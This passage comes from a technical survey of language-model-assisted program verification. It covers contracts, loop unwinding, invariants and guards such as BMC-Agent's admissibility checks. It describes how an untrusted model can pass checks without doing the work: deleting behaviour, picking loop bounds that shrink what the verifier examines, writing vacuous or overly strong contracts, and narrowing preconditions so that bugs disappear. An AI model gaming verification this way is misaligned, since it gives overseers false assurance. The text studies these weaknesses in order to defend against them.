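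If the original program is correct, AGR always stops and proves it. If not, each repair removes at least one violating trace and adds none, but there may be infinitely many to remove. In one test, M2 had only four states but contained a loop that could produce violations of any length. Frenkel and colleagues tried three repair strategies on it:

- Removing one trace at a time ran out of time.
- Blocking the last step of each violating trace produced a working program with eight states.
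- Removing every trace that ended in the same state as a violation left an empty program.

Frenkel and colleagues call the empty program a trivial but valid repair. A language model that is allowed to edit the code can also pass verification by removing behaviour, for example by deleting the feature that caused the failure. Keeping P fixed prevents the model from weakening the safety requirement, but it doesn't stop the model from removing useful behaviour that P doesn't require.

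Comparing the edited function with its previous version gives some protection against this, and Charalambous and colleagues use contracts to do it. In their example, a function is supposed to shrink a box but doesn't reduce its height, and an edit fixes the mistake. A caller reads only the width. The language model writes a contract for the old function that specifies the new width but allows any height, and the verifier confirms it. The tool then runs the new code symbolically and proves that its width always agrees with the contract, so the edit can't affect this caller.

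Charalambous and colleagues tested the comparison on 272 pairs of C functions. Without contracts, the tool reached a verdict on 70 pairs and never declared two different functions equivalent. With contracts, it reached a verdict on 102 to 106 pairs, but 38 to 40 of these verdicts were false alarms. With one model, the tool also declared one pair equivalent that the benchmark labels as different. They attribute this to the benchmark's stricter definition of equivalence.

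The comparison has gaps that matter if the edit comes from a hostile author. It doesn't detect an edit that makes a function run forever. Its check of side effects covers only changes made through pointer parameters, so it could miss an edit that also changes a global variable. It can show only that the new version is as good as the old one, which helps little if nobody has checked the old one.

### Why every check must use the same versions

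Once contracts and code both change from round to round, a tool has to keep track of which versions each result applies to. The buffer program from the previous section shows what can go wrong. `get_index(n)` returns n, and `main` uses `get_index(9)` as an index into an eight-byte buffer. Suppose the model tries two contracts, both without a precondition:

| Round | Postcondition | Component check | System check |
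|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result is below 8 | fails | passes |
| 2 | The result equals n | passes | fails |

Both checks have now passed once. A tool that only recorded whether each check had passed would declare the program safe, even though the program writes outside the buffer. The system check in round 1 relied on a contract that the function doesn't meet, and the component check in round 2 confirmed a different contract. No single contract passes both checks, because the program is unsafe.

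Old versions of the code cause the same problem. Suppose the model changes the function to return `n % 8`, and the first contract then passes both checks. If the model later changes the line back to return `n`, perhaps to fix a failing test, the earlier component result no longer applies, even though the contract hasn't changed.

The published algorithms of PolyVer and ConVer avoid this mistake. PolyVer runs each system check with contracts that have just passed the component check. ConVer reruns the system check and all component checks after each revision, and reports success only if they all pass.

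Rerunning everything is the simplest rule, but it takes a lot of computation for large programs. A tool that tracks exactly what changed can safely keep some results. In this table, "callers" includes `main`, and a recursive function counts as its own caller.

| Change to a function | Recheck the function? | Recheck its callers? |
|---|---|---|
| Different body | yes | no |
| Stronger postcondition | yes | no |
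| Weaker postcondition | no | yes |
| Stronger precondition | no | yes |
| Weaker precondition | yes | no |
| More memory in the frame condition | no | yes |
| Less memory in the frame condition | yes | no |

For example, a caller that was safe when the function guaranteed a result below 8 is still safe when the function guarantees a result below 4. The function itself needs a new check because its guarantee is now stronger. The table applies only if the callers were checked against the contract and not the inlined body. The tool also has to prove that the new contract is stronger or weaker than the old one. A language model asked to weaken a postcondition may return one that is weaker in one respect and stronger in another, and then both the function and its callers need a new check.

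A change can also have effects well beyond the function and its callers. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a linked-list library whose function `list_length` counts the elements in an ordinary C integer. The first contract didn't limit the length of the list, and the proof failed because the count could overflow. Adding a precondition that the length must fit in an integer fixed this.

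But for a program that adds two elements, removes one and then calls `list_length`, the verifier now had to prove that the list was short enough. The contracts of `list_push` and `list_remove` guaranteed only that some list would exist afterwards, not how long it would be. Both functions met these contracts and neither calls `list_length`, but their contracts still had to state which elements the list contains after each call before the program's use of the library could be proved safe.

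In Accord, Li and colleagues' tool, many language-model agents work on proofs in parallel. When a shared contract changes, a coordinating agent pauses the affected work, and Accord rechecks everything that depends on the contract, directly or through other functions. Before the final human review, Accord rebuilds all the proofs and confirms that they match a frozen copy of the source code. Li and colleagues used it to prove memory safety for 259 C functions under stated assumptions. In the four cases with detailed measurements, calls to the proof checker took 79% to 95% of the time the agents spent on tools, partly because each change meant recompiling the files that depended on it.

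## Checking one function: bounds, loop invariants and full proofs

The refinement loop treats every passed component check alike, although a bounded model checker may have covered only runs with a few loop iterations, while a full proof covers every run that the precondition allows. The system check assumes that every contract holds in full, so the guarantee for the whole program is no stronger than the weakest component check. If nine functions have full proofs and the check of the tenth covers only up to ten loop iterations, the guarantee does not cover runs in which the tenth function loops more than ten times.

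### Unwinding a loop

Copying a loop's body up to a fixed limit, as a bounded model checker does, is called unwinding. With a limit of three, the result looks like this, following the CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*:

```c
if (cond) {
    BODY
    if (cond) {
        BODY
        if (cond) {
            BODY
            assert(!cond);    // unwinding assertion
        }
    }
}
```

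The `if` statements let a run leave the loop early. The last line is the unwinding assertion, which fails if some run still needs another iteration. If it passes, the copies cover every run of the loop, so the bounded check is as strong as a full proof. If the tool leaves the assertion out, it silently discards every run that needs more iterations, as if the last line were `assume(!cond)`.

CBMC can often work out a sufficient limit for unwinding a loop from the code. Otherwise the user has to set one slightly higher than the number of iterations. A loop that runs 100 times needs a limit of 101, because the program evaluates the loop condition 101 times.

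### How a cut loop hides the rest of the program

This program writes to `buf[100]`, far outside its eight-byte buffer:

```c
unsigned char buf[8];

unsigned count(void) {
    unsigned i = 0;
    while (i < 100) i++;
    return i;
}

int main(void) {
    unsigned i = count();
    buf[i] = 1;
}
```

If the limit is 10 and unwinding assertions are off, the verifier discards every run of `count` inside the loop, because each run needs 100 iterations. No run reaches the `return`, where the verifier would test the postcondition, so any postcondition passes, including "false".

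In the system check, the stub for `count` assumes this postcondition. Assuming "false" discards every run that reaches the call, so the verifier never checks the write to the buffer. Both checks pass, and the tool reports that the unsafe program is safe.

A check of the whole program with the same limit would also miss the bad write. With contracts, though, the mistake also affects checks that look complete. The stub contains no loop, so the check of `main` passes even with unwinding assertions on and a limit of 1,000. Checks of every other caller of `count` rely on the same false contract.

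A test for vacuous passes may miss the problem. The postcondition "the result is below 8" also passes the cut check, and its stub returns values from 0 to 7. An `assert(false)` after the call in `main` is therefore reachable, so the test finds nothing wrong. The same test just before the `return` in `count` would expose the problem, but only because no run reaches that point. Suppose instead that `count` takes an argument n between 0 and 100 and loops n times. Short runs now reach the `return`, so this test also finds nothing wrong, yet the false postcondition "the result is at most 20" still passes. The unwinding assertion detects the problem in all these versions.

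A check that silently cuts loops could therefore accept the overly strong postconditions that ConVer's language models tended to write for loop-heavy functions.

### Current defaults

CBMC has generated unwinding assertions by default since version 6.0, according to *cbmc* in the Ubuntu Manpages. Users can turn them off individually or together with the other standard checks. They were optional in earlier versions, and the page on loop unwinding still describes them that way. The CProver manual lists setting a loop limit without them among the options that trigger a warning. The assertions matter especially for users of CBMC's starter kit, which sets the limit to 1 by default, according to CBMC's *What is loop unwinding?*. With that limit and no unwinding assertions, CBMC would discard almost every run that enters a loop.

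BMC-Agent uses CBMC 5.95.1 by default, and Sun and colleagues don't say whether they turned on unwinding assertions. They say a clean result applies only within the unwinding bound, but a language model chooses that bound for each function, and the function's callers are then checked using its contract instead of its code. A bound that is too low makes the check fail if the assertions are on, but makes it easier to pass if they are off. With the assertions off, an untrusted model therefore controls how much of the code the verifier examines.

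ESBMC also appears to insert the assertions by default. In an example from its *Usage* page, a loop counts down from an arbitrary number, and a run with a limit of 3 and no other options fails on the unwinding assertion. The exception is a bug-finding mode that replaces these assertions with assumptions. The *Verification Algorithms* page says this would normally be unsound but is acceptable here because the mode can't prove a program correct. An automated workflow therefore mustn't count "no bug found" in this mode as a pass.

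Kani, the verifier for Rust, also reports a failure when the loop limit is too low. Its tutorial *Loops, unwinding, and bounds* uses a function that fills the start of a buffer with zeros but writes one position too many. With an unwinding limit of 1, the unwinding assertion fails and Kani marks the other 66 checks "undetermined". With no limit, Kani never finishes. With a limit of 11, it finds the real error.

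Unwinding assertions don't remove every bound. The tutorial's test code uses only buffers of ten bytes, so a passing check doesn't show that the function works on larger ones. In an assume-guarantee proof, the size limit has to appear in the function's precondition, where each caller must establish it. If it appears only in the test code around the function, the stub accepts larger buffers, on which the function was never checked. Pirzada and colleagues reduced some of ConVer's loop-heavy test programs to arrays of at most six or eight elements, so those passes don't show that the programs are correct for longer arrays.

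### Loop invariants

Sometimes a sufficient limit exists but the resulting formula is too large. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which the virtual-machine software Firecracker uses to restrict the rate of input and output. For 64-bit numbers, the loop runs at most 93 times, so a limit of 94 covers every run, but the check with that limit had not finished after an hour.

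A loop invariant avoids the copies. It is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. It is true at the start, before the first iteration.
2. Each iteration preserves it. If it is true and the loop condition holds, it is true again after the body.
3. It is strong enough at the end. Together with the fact that the loop condition has become false, it implies what the rest of the proof needs.

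By induction, a statement that meets the first two conditions is true after any number of iterations. To check the second condition, the verifier gives arbitrary values to the variables that the loop changes, assumes the invariant and the loop condition, executes the body once and asserts the invariant. The work this takes doesn't depend on how many times the loop runs.

Pirzada and colleagues illustrate this with a loop that adds the numbers from 0 to n − 1. It can be written as follows:

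```c
unsigned i = 0, sum = 0;
while (i < n) {
    sum += i;
    i++;
}
```

To prove that `sum` ends as n(n − 1)/2, we use the invariant sum = i(i − 1)/2. Both sides are 0 at the start. If the invariant is true before an iteration, the new sum is i(i − 1)/2 + i = i(i + 1)/2, which is the invariant for i + 1. When the loop ends with i = n, the sum is n(n − 1)/2.

That last step also requires the invariant to state that i is at most n. When the condition `i < n` becomes false, it implies only that i is at least n, and both bounds are needed to conclude that i equals n. Each candidate in the table includes this extra clause.

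| Candidate invariant | True at the start? | Preserved? | Strong enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum = i(i − 1)/2 | yes | yes | yes |
| sum = i(i − 1)/2, and i is at least 1 | no | yes | yes |
| sum = i(i + 1)/2 | yes | no | no |
| if i = n, then sum = n(n − 1)/2 | yes | no | yes |
| sum is at least 0 | yes | yes | no |

The third candidate has a typical off-by-one error. It holds at the start because both sides are 0, but after the first iteration the sum is still 0 and the formula gives 1. The fourth candidate is true in every real run, but it fails because it gives no information about the sum until the loop ends. So any statement that passes the checks is true, whoever proposed it, though a true statement can still fail them.

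Even the correct candidate can fail because of integer overflow. If the program computes i(i − 1) in 32 bits, the product wraps round when i reaches 65,537. The second condition then fails, although the sum still fits in 32 bits. Either limiting n to 65,536 in the precondition or computing the product in 64 bits fixes the proof. A model that treats integers as unbounded would easily miss this overflow, but a verifier that represents machine integers exactly detects it.

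The tool must submit the invariant as something to check. According to ESBMC's *Loop Invariants* page, the recommended mode reports an error if the invariant is false at the start or an iteration breaks it. If the invariant is correct but weak, ESBMC still uses it as a hint and tries to finish the proof by other means. The page warns that ESBMC doesn't yet correctly handle nested loops with several invariants. By contrast, one example on the *Usage* page states claims about a loop as plain `assume` statements. ESBMC doesn't check these claims, so a false one can make it ignore the run that contains the bug.

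For the greatest common divisor, Delmas and colleagues used an invariant about two working variables, a and b, which start as the inputs x and y. The invariant is that a is positive and that a number divides both x and y exactly when it divides both a and b. The loop ends when b is 0. Every number divides 0, so a divides both itself and b, and therefore both x and y.

To complete this argument, the solver, Z3, has to apply the statement about all divisors to one particular number, a, which it couldn't do for 64-bit remainders. Delmas and colleagues therefore replaced the intended postcondition, that the result divides both inputs, with the weaker one that the result is positive. With this contract, the invariant removed the bound on iterations, and all 202 of Kani's checks passed in 0.54 seconds, including a proof that the loop terminates. Using the contract in place of the function cuts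 the time to check the caller from hours to seconds. The contract guarantees that the caller can safely divide by the result, but not that the division leaves no remainder.

### When the model also writes the proof

Deductive verifiers such as Frama-C/WP, Dafny and Verus turn a function, its contract and its loop invariants into logical formulas, which a solver tries to prove. If the solver fails, the author adds intermediate assertions or lemmas. A proof assistant such as Lean requires the author to write more of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. In both cases a language model can write the missing parts, and the checker rejects a proof that doesn't work. The tool also has to reject shortcuts such as an `assume` statement or a newly declared axiom, because a single false assumption can make any statement provable.

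Early systems of this kind mostly generated annotations for deductive verifiers. AutoSpec (2024) writes contracts and invariants for C programs, SpecGen (2025) does so for Java, and AutoVerus (2025) writes the proof annotations that Verus needs for Rust. Sun and colleagues compared BMC-Agent with AutoSpec on 251 C programs, giving each system five attempts per program with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Frama-C/WP checked the generated annotations and the benchmark's own properties. BMC-Agent solved 209 programs, and AutoSpec solved 219, up from 199 in its published evaluation. Sun and colleagues attribute AutoSpec's lead to its repeated attempts to find missing loop invariants.

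With the same model, SpecGen solved 116 of 120 Java programs and BMC-Agent solved 112, but a single attempt by BMC-Agent succeeded more often (88% against 85%). These results are weaker evidence of safety than the C results. The Java verifier only checked the code against contracts the systems had written themselves, so a system could score well with weak contracts. In the C benchmark, the annotations had to be strong enough to prove fixed properties.

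Results on later benchmarks depend heavily on which parts the model has to write. DafnyBench provides Dafny programs with their specifications but without the invariants and assertions that the verifier needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a re-evaluation in which the best model restored enough of these for verification to succeed in about 89% of cases, and at least one model succeeded in about 96%.

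*VeriContest* (2026) tests models on writing code, specifications and proofs, both separately and together, using 1,006 competitive-programming problems for Rust and Verus. Among ten models evaluated by May 2026, the best scores were 97.51% for code, 57.16% for specifications, 13.82% for proofs and 6.76% for all three together.

By October, proofs were no longer the obstacle on VeriContest. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem of every problem in Lean, in a median of three minutes and for about a dollar each. Lean's kernel checked all the proofs, and none used axioms beyond the standard three. The agents could revise a proof whenever Lean rejected it. Verus proofs of the same problems were public, but no Lean proofs existed, so the agents couldn't simply have recalled the answers. The paper's team verifies Rust code for customers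 and doesn't yet know how well the result carries over to that code, where people have to write the specifications from scratch.

A second result from the same month supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses an off-the-shelf model without further training. The system proved or disproved the statements in all 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark and 597 of 600 in NTP4VC, a collection of the formulas that verifiers produce when they check code.

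*AlgoVeri* (2026), published in February, gave models the same specifications in three languages and found Dafny the most practical, because its solver automates much of the proof. Models still struggled with Verus and Lean. The October systems used newer models and different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but models can clearly now write proofs in Lean.

Larger programs are still difficult. *Vero* (2026) asks agents to write both code and proofs for 43 multi-module Lean projects. The best agent met over 80% of the individual specifications, but it failed to find the invariants shared by different parts of a project or to keep the whole project consistent. An assume-guarantee proof depends on this kind of agreement between components.

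### Accepted code without a postcondition

A verifier can also accept most programs because it has little to prove. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each of the 164 small tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

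The method's prompt puts the expected results into `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs. Dafny therefore checked that the code was well formed and terminated, but not that it computed the right result. On two harder sets of tasks, about 90% of the accepted programs also lacked a postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues blame how people use the acceptance rate as a measure, rather than the method itself.

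In an assume-guarantee proof, a missing postcondition is fairly harmless, because any caller that needs that guarantee will fail its own check. The danger is in assuming that functions do what their users want because each one passed its check separately.

### Guarantee, cost and feedback

The approaches differ most in what they offer when a check fails.

| Approach | What a pass covers | Main cost | What a failure returns |
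|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded check, unwinding assertions off | Runs within the limit | A formula that grows with the limit | A concrete execution |
| Bounded check, unwinding assertions passed | All runs the precondition allows | The same, with a limit high enough for every loop | A concrete execution, or notice that the limit is too low |
| Model checker with loop invariants | Any number of iterations | Finding the invariants | The condition that failed, often with a state no real run reaches |
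| Deductive verifier | Any number of iterations | Invariants, assertions and lemmas | A formula the solver couldn't prove |
| Proof assistant | Any number of iterations | A detailed proof | The unfinished part of the proof, or a proof that the statement is false |

Deductive verifiers like Dafny and proof assistants like Lean can also directly express statements that ESBMC's contracts can't, such as "every element of this array is positive". Because of this limitation in ESBMC, Pirzada and colleagues had to leave out programs whose proofs need such statements.

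The cost gap between bounded checking and full proof has become small. Sun and colleagues estimate that BMC-Agent spent about 15 cents and 85 seconds per function on 600 functions of an AI-generated operating system, extrapolating from the 43% of model calls whose usage they had logged. VeriContest's Lean proofs cost about a dollar per theorem. The tasks differ because BMC-Agent also had to write the contracts and investigate counterexamples, but neither price would rule out routine use.

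The main advantage of a bounded check is the concrete execution it produces when it finds an error. Delmas and colleagues describe a function in Amazon's networking library s2n-quic that calculates how much data fits into a packet. More than 16 million random tests over ten minutes found no error, while Kani found a failing case in 20 seconds. When a deductive verifier cannot complete a proof, the cause is less clear. The code may be wrong, the contract too strong or the invariant too weak, or the solver may have needed more time. A failed invariant check can also mislead. For the fourth candidate in the summation table, the verifier would return a state with i = n − 1 and a sum the loop can never produce. The invariant should then be strengthened and the code left unchanged.

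### Whether bounded loops are still needed

The case for replacing bounded loop checks with full proofs is strongest when the code's author may be hostile. An author who knows that the check covers inputs of up to ten bytes can make the harmful behaviour depend on the eleventh. Ordinary errors may also lie beyond the limit. According to Kani's tutorial, parsers often need more than 10 or 20 characters before they behave strangely, and Kani scales poorly on such inputs. Parsers also handle data from outside the program, so leaving longer inputs unchecked is risky. If a model can write a full proof for a dollar, there is little reason to accept that risk.

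A proof assistant could also avoid the compromise in the greatest-common-divisor example. Z3 couldn't find the step that applies a statement about all divisors to the number a, but in a proof assistant the proof's author can write that step in one line.

A bounded check whose unwinding assertions pass is a proof for every input that the precondition allows, so an invariant adds nothing for a loop over the four bytes of a 32-bit number. Bounded checks also suit the early rounds of refinement, when the code and contracts are often wrong and the model needs a concrete case to repair them. The October results don't show how well full proofs would work in those rounds, because the VeriContest agents started from fixed specifications. *Vero* shows that agents still struggle to keep the proofs of a whole project consistent. It leaves it to future benchmarks to test how well agents maintain proofs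 as code changes.

A tool can use bounded checks to find mistakes while the code and contracts are changing. Before accepting the program, it should require every loop to have either a passing unwinding assertion or a checked invariant. If any loop has neither, the function hasn't passed its component check, however many iterations the verifier has examined. The tool should also write any remaining limit on input size into the precondition.

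## When a counterexample is removed by narrowing the precondition

Adding a requirement to a precondition, such as a limit on input size, leaves the verifier with fewer runs to examine. If the requirement rules out the state in which a counterexample starts, the counterexample disappears, whether every caller already meets the requirement or it hides a bug that some caller can trigger. Sun and colleagues therefore note that the disappearance "carries no information on its own".

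The function `read_u32`, which reads four bytes, could have callers of both kinds:

```c
uint32_t parse_packet(const uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
    bool ok = len >= 8 && read_u32(buf) == PACKET_MARK;
    return ok ? decode_header(buf, len) : 0;
}

uint32_t read_tag(const uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
    if (len < 3) return 0;
    return read_u32(buf) % 16777216u;    // keep the first three bytes
}
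```

The first caller, `parse_packet`, is adapted from one in Sun and colleagues' example. Suppose a programmer adds the second, `read_tag`, to read a three-byte tag. If `buf` holds exactly `len` bytes, `parse_packet` always gives `read_u32` at least eight bytes to read from. But `read_tag` may give it only three, and `read_u32` then reads past the end of the buffer. If its precondition requires four readable bytes, `read_u32` passes its component check whether or not `read_tag` exists.

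A stub that asserts the precondition would report the bad call in `read_tag`. But the contract generator can remove that counterexample in the same way, by requiring callers of `read_tag` to supply four bytes. It can repeat this for each caller in turn until it reaches a function with no callers in the program. Every check then passes, but avoiding the bug now depends on unchecked code outside the program meeting that function's precondition.

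### How BMC-Agent examines a counterexample

BMC-Agent tries to interpret a counterexample before changing a contract. Its language model drafts the contracts of called functions first, so `read_u32` has a contract by the time the model reaches `parse_packet`. If a function's body and its call sites suggest different contracts, the model records the disagreement and can look up more call sites. The model also chooses which called functions the verifier should analyse using their real bodies. A fixed rule includes small local functions without loops, recursion or memory allocation, and the model can't exclude them.

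After the component checks, BMC-Agent groups the counterexamples by function and type of error. It then puts a few from each group through four stages:

1. The tool replaces the stubs with the real functions and repeats the check on the same inputs. If the error disappears, the counterexample relied on behaviour that the real functions don't have.
2. The solver looks for a caller that can supply those inputs, and then works upwards through that caller's own callers.
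3. A language model writes a test program that starts at the top of this chain of calls. The tool compiles and runs the program, and ignores any crash that happens before the call to the function under check.
4. Fixed rules, and then a language model, judge whether the situation could arise in the deployed system. This "realism audit" might reject a counterexample that needs an impossible hardware state.

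The second stage distinguishes `parse_packet` from `read_tag`. The solver searches each caller for a run that passes a pointer to only three readable bytes. It finds one in `read_tag`, with `len` equal to 3, so the counterexample may be a real bug. Without `read_tag`, the solver would find no such run, and the counterexample would go to the refinement step.

Because the second stage examines each call separately, it can accept a chain of calls that no single run could follow. For example, one call might require a flag to be set and the next might require it to be clear. If the test program in the third stage crashes, it shows that a single run can follow the whole chain. If it doesn't crash, the bug may still be real, because the program controls only part of the system's state.

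### Four conditions for a safe refinement

A refinement in BMC-Agent adds one clause, either to the precondition of the function under check or to the postcondition of a function that it calls. Sun and colleagues call the refinement admissible if it meets four conditions:

- It is effective: the new contract excludes the rejected counterexample.
- It is satisfiable: the new contract still allows some execution.
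- It is non-deleting: validation has also rejected every other counterexample that the clause excludes.
- It is justified: no observed caller can break a new precondition, and the called function can't break a new postcondition when it starts in a state that its precondition allows.

The model's first precondition for `read_u32` requires `p` to be non-null. In the rejected counterexample, `p` points to three readable bytes. The table checks possible additions to the precondition against three of the conditions.

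| Added requirement | Effective? | Satisfiable? | Justified without `read_tag`? | Justified with `read_tag`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one readable byte | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `p` is null | yes | no | no | no |
| At least four readable bytes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| At least 64 readable bytes | yes | yes | no | no |

Only the third requirement is acceptable, and only in the program without `read_tag`. It also excludes counterexamples with zero, one or two readable bytes, so it meets the non-deleting condition only if validation rejected those too.

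Sun and colleagues prove that an admissible refinement keeps every counterexample that an observed caller can trigger. Suppose an observed caller reaches the function in a state s, and the run from s ends in an error. The new precondition is justified, so s satisfies it and the component check still covers s. Nothing else in the check has changed, so the run from s still ends in the same error.

The proof for a new postcondition is similar. Every value the real function returns satisfies the postcondition, so the stub can still return it. This holds only if the caller met the real function's precondition, so the tool must also assert that precondition at the call.

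### What the guard enforces

Before BMC-Agent accepts a refinement, a guard runs an approximate check of these conditions. The clause is effective by construction. The `assert(false)` test for vacuous passes can show whether the contract is satisfiable. To check that the clause is justified, the solver asserts it at the observed call sites or at the called function's return. If the guard rejects a clause, the model receives the reason and can propose another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

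The guard doesn't enforce the non-deleting condition, because it would have to consider counterexamples that the solver never returned. The tool still keeps bugs that an observed caller can trigger, since the proof of this uses only justification. But a counterexample that needs a call from outside the program can be removed before anyone has looked at it.

The justification check can miss a caller that violates the precondition in a loop iteration beyond the solver's limit. The check also covers only the calls the tool has found, and the tool can easily miss calls through function pointers. If a function has no observed callers, any precondition counts as justified under the definition.

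### What BMC-Agent found

Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on 600 functions of VibeOS, a largely AI-written operating system. The tool merged 3,670 raw counterexamples into 785 groups, and 161 cases reached the realism audit. BMC-Agent reported 43, and the researchers confirmed 21 of these as bugs by reading the source. In 611 rounds of refinement, the tool rejected 95 proposed clauses. An unguarded tool would have accepted them, though the figures don't show how many would have hidden a bug.

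The comparison was with FM-Agent, a tool in which a language model both infers the contracts and judges whether the code meets them. *FM-Agent* (2026) acknowledges that this method can't ensure soundness and presents scale as its advantage.

| | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 120 | 43 |
| Confirmed bugs | 20 | 21 |
| Functions with a confirmed bug | 20 | 13 |
| Numeric errors | 11 | 13 |
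| Bounds and pointer errors | 2 | 7 |
| Broken interface promises or wrong order of steps | 6 | 0 |
| Packet-format errors | 1 | 1 |

BMC-Agent's reports were far more likely to be right than FM-Agent's, but it also missed many bugs. Excluding the six functions with broken promises or steps in the wrong order, FM-Agent found bugs in 14 functions, and BMC-Agent has a confirmed bug in only four of them. It could have missed the other ten at any step, from the choice of checks to the realism audit, so a clean result from BMC-Agent on such code is weak evidence of safety.

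The researchers also switched off parts of the tool on 47 functions that contained 11 of the confirmed bugs. Without the test programs of the third stage, BMC-Agent found seven of the 11. With fixed verifier settings it found two, and without the realism audit it found one. The audit is a filter, but Sun and colleagues explain that removing it loses bugs because the refinement step also uses it to identify what is wrong with a contract. The experiment counted only bugs that the full tool had already found, so it may understate how well the reduced versions did.

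In a test on 29 Linux driver programs, each program had a fixed error location that some run could reach. BMC-Agent reached it in 18 programs, while CBMC, the same model checker without the agents, reached it in 10. BMC-Agent left the other 11 undecided and declared none of them safe. This is better evidence about false passes than the VibeOS results, but with only 29 programs, the false-pass rate could still be as high as about 10%.

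By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues proposed. Most of the fixes correct the handling of clocks or power management after an error. The researchers also confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects by reading the source, and 32 of those were in the bootloader u-boot.

### Where the requirement leaves the program

In the program without `read_tag`, the solver can prove that every call gives `read_u32` four readable bytes if `buf` holds at least `len` bytes. This condition moves from `decode_header` to `parse_packet`, which passes both arguments on unchanged. But `parse_packet` is public, so code outside the program can call it with a false length. Outside code can also pass three bytes directly to `read_u32`, which is public too. These calls remain possible even though no observed caller makes them.

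The developer can make the code reject bad input. A safer version of `read_u32` would take a length as a second argument and return an error if it is below four. The caller must still pass the correct length, which a C function can't check. In safe Rust, a byte slice carries its own length, so the function needs no precondition.

Another choice is to publish the precondition along with the verification result. *Re:Form* (2025) gives examples in which a trained model turns hidden assumptions into explicit preconditions, such as requiring x to be non-zero in a function that computes 100 / x. Explicit preconditions help programmers who can read the contract and meet it, but not when the input comes from an attacker.

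*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) describes an Android audio driver in which a reasonable assumption about user input would hide a real bug. The driver rejects a 64-bit number from the user if it is above 16, then stores it in a 32-bit variable and uses it as the loop limit for a 16-element array. A large negative number passes the test, and the conversion can turn it into 17. The loop then writes past the end of the array. A language model might well assume that the input lies between 0 and 16, as it does in normal use, and under that assumption the driver is safe.

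EVIDENT is a tool that screens warnings from other bug finders. A language model writes a small program around the suspicious code, and a static analyser checks whether the error can occur there. When the model could set the input values, EVIDENT dismissed nine of 40 confirmed bugs, eight of them because the range of values was too narrow. When every number could take any value of its type, EVIDENT dismissed one. With further checks on the generated program, it dismissed none, but it cleared 102 of 160 false alarms instead of 116. For data that an attacker controls, keeping the real bugs matters more than clearing those extra false alarms.

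### Monitoring the assumption at run time

The third choice is to test the requirement while the program runs. In *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), a language model judges whether code is secure and writes the assumptions behind each "secure" judgement into the source as assertions. A fuzzer then runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for any that violate the assertions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, violated assertions revealed 36% of the bugs found on one benchmark and 41% on another.

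One assertion concerned gpsd, a program that reads satellite-navigation receivers. It encoded the model's assumption that the number of visible satellites never exceeds 184, the size of the array that holds their data. But more than ten drivers copied this number straight from incoming packets, so a crafted packet could set it to 256. The developers first limited the number in one function that reads the array, and days later in about ten drivers. Months later, they enlarged the array to 230 entries because one type of receiver could legitimately report that many satellites. The limit of 184 had been necessary for memory safety with the original array, but it was too low for that receiver.

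A fuzzer may never try the input that breaks an assertion. Keeping the assertion in the finished program protects every run, but a violation then stops the program, and an attacker may be able to exploit that.

Some requirements concern a sequence of steps. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which monitors the tool calls of an AI agent. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. After every action, the contract has one of three values:

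| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IDLE | The run has broken the assumption, and no continuation can repair it |
| FAIL | The run has broken the guarantee beyond repair, but not the assumption |
| ACTIVE | Neither has happened |

In one example, the guarantee is that a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, the contract's value becomes FAIL, and ContrAgent blocks the refund. If the guarantee is instead that a confirmation eventually follows each refund, the contract's value stays ACTIVE while the confirmation is missing, because one could still arrive, and becomes FAIL only if the session ends without one.

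During a live session, ContrAgent blocks an event that makes a contract IDLE as well as one that makes it FAIL. An author therefore gains nothing from an impossible assumption, since the monitor would block everything. (ContrAgent also checks contracts for such assumptions in advance.)

Scoring a recorded session is more lenient. Suppose an agent breaks its guarantee by paying the $50 refund, and the environment then breaks the contract's assumption. The final value is IDLE, so the scorer doesn't count the violation against the agent. The agent would be at fault under Abadi and Lamport's stricter reading, in which the guarantee must hold for one step longer than the assumption. A scorer can apply that reading by also recording whether the value was ever FAIL.

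Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With blocking, the system refused 98% of forbidden tasks, up from 32%, and completed 90% of permitted tasks, down from 91%. The monitor relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately, and people reviewed the contracts before use.

### Mistaken authors

People also write preconditions that are too narrow. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 verification harnesses, the small programs that set up inputs and call the code under check. Most were probably written by people, and 63% restricted the inputs. In 11 harnesses, the conditions on what to check were wrong or contradictory. One harness writer used the condition "the address is not A or is not B" to divide addresses between two proofs. When A and B differ, every address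 satisfies this condition, so one proof had no inputs left and passed without checking anything.

Measuring which lines the verifier reaches exposes many such mistakes. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) found a harness for the operating system FreeRTOS that covered only about 11% of the code because it fixed the packet length at an invalid value. In their own harnesses, they added the smallest precondition that removed an apparent false alarm, then looked for callers that could break it. Their work exposed 19 new bugs. They had no tool for the second step, which BMC-Agent gives to a solver, and used their intuition to decide which preconditions to pursue.

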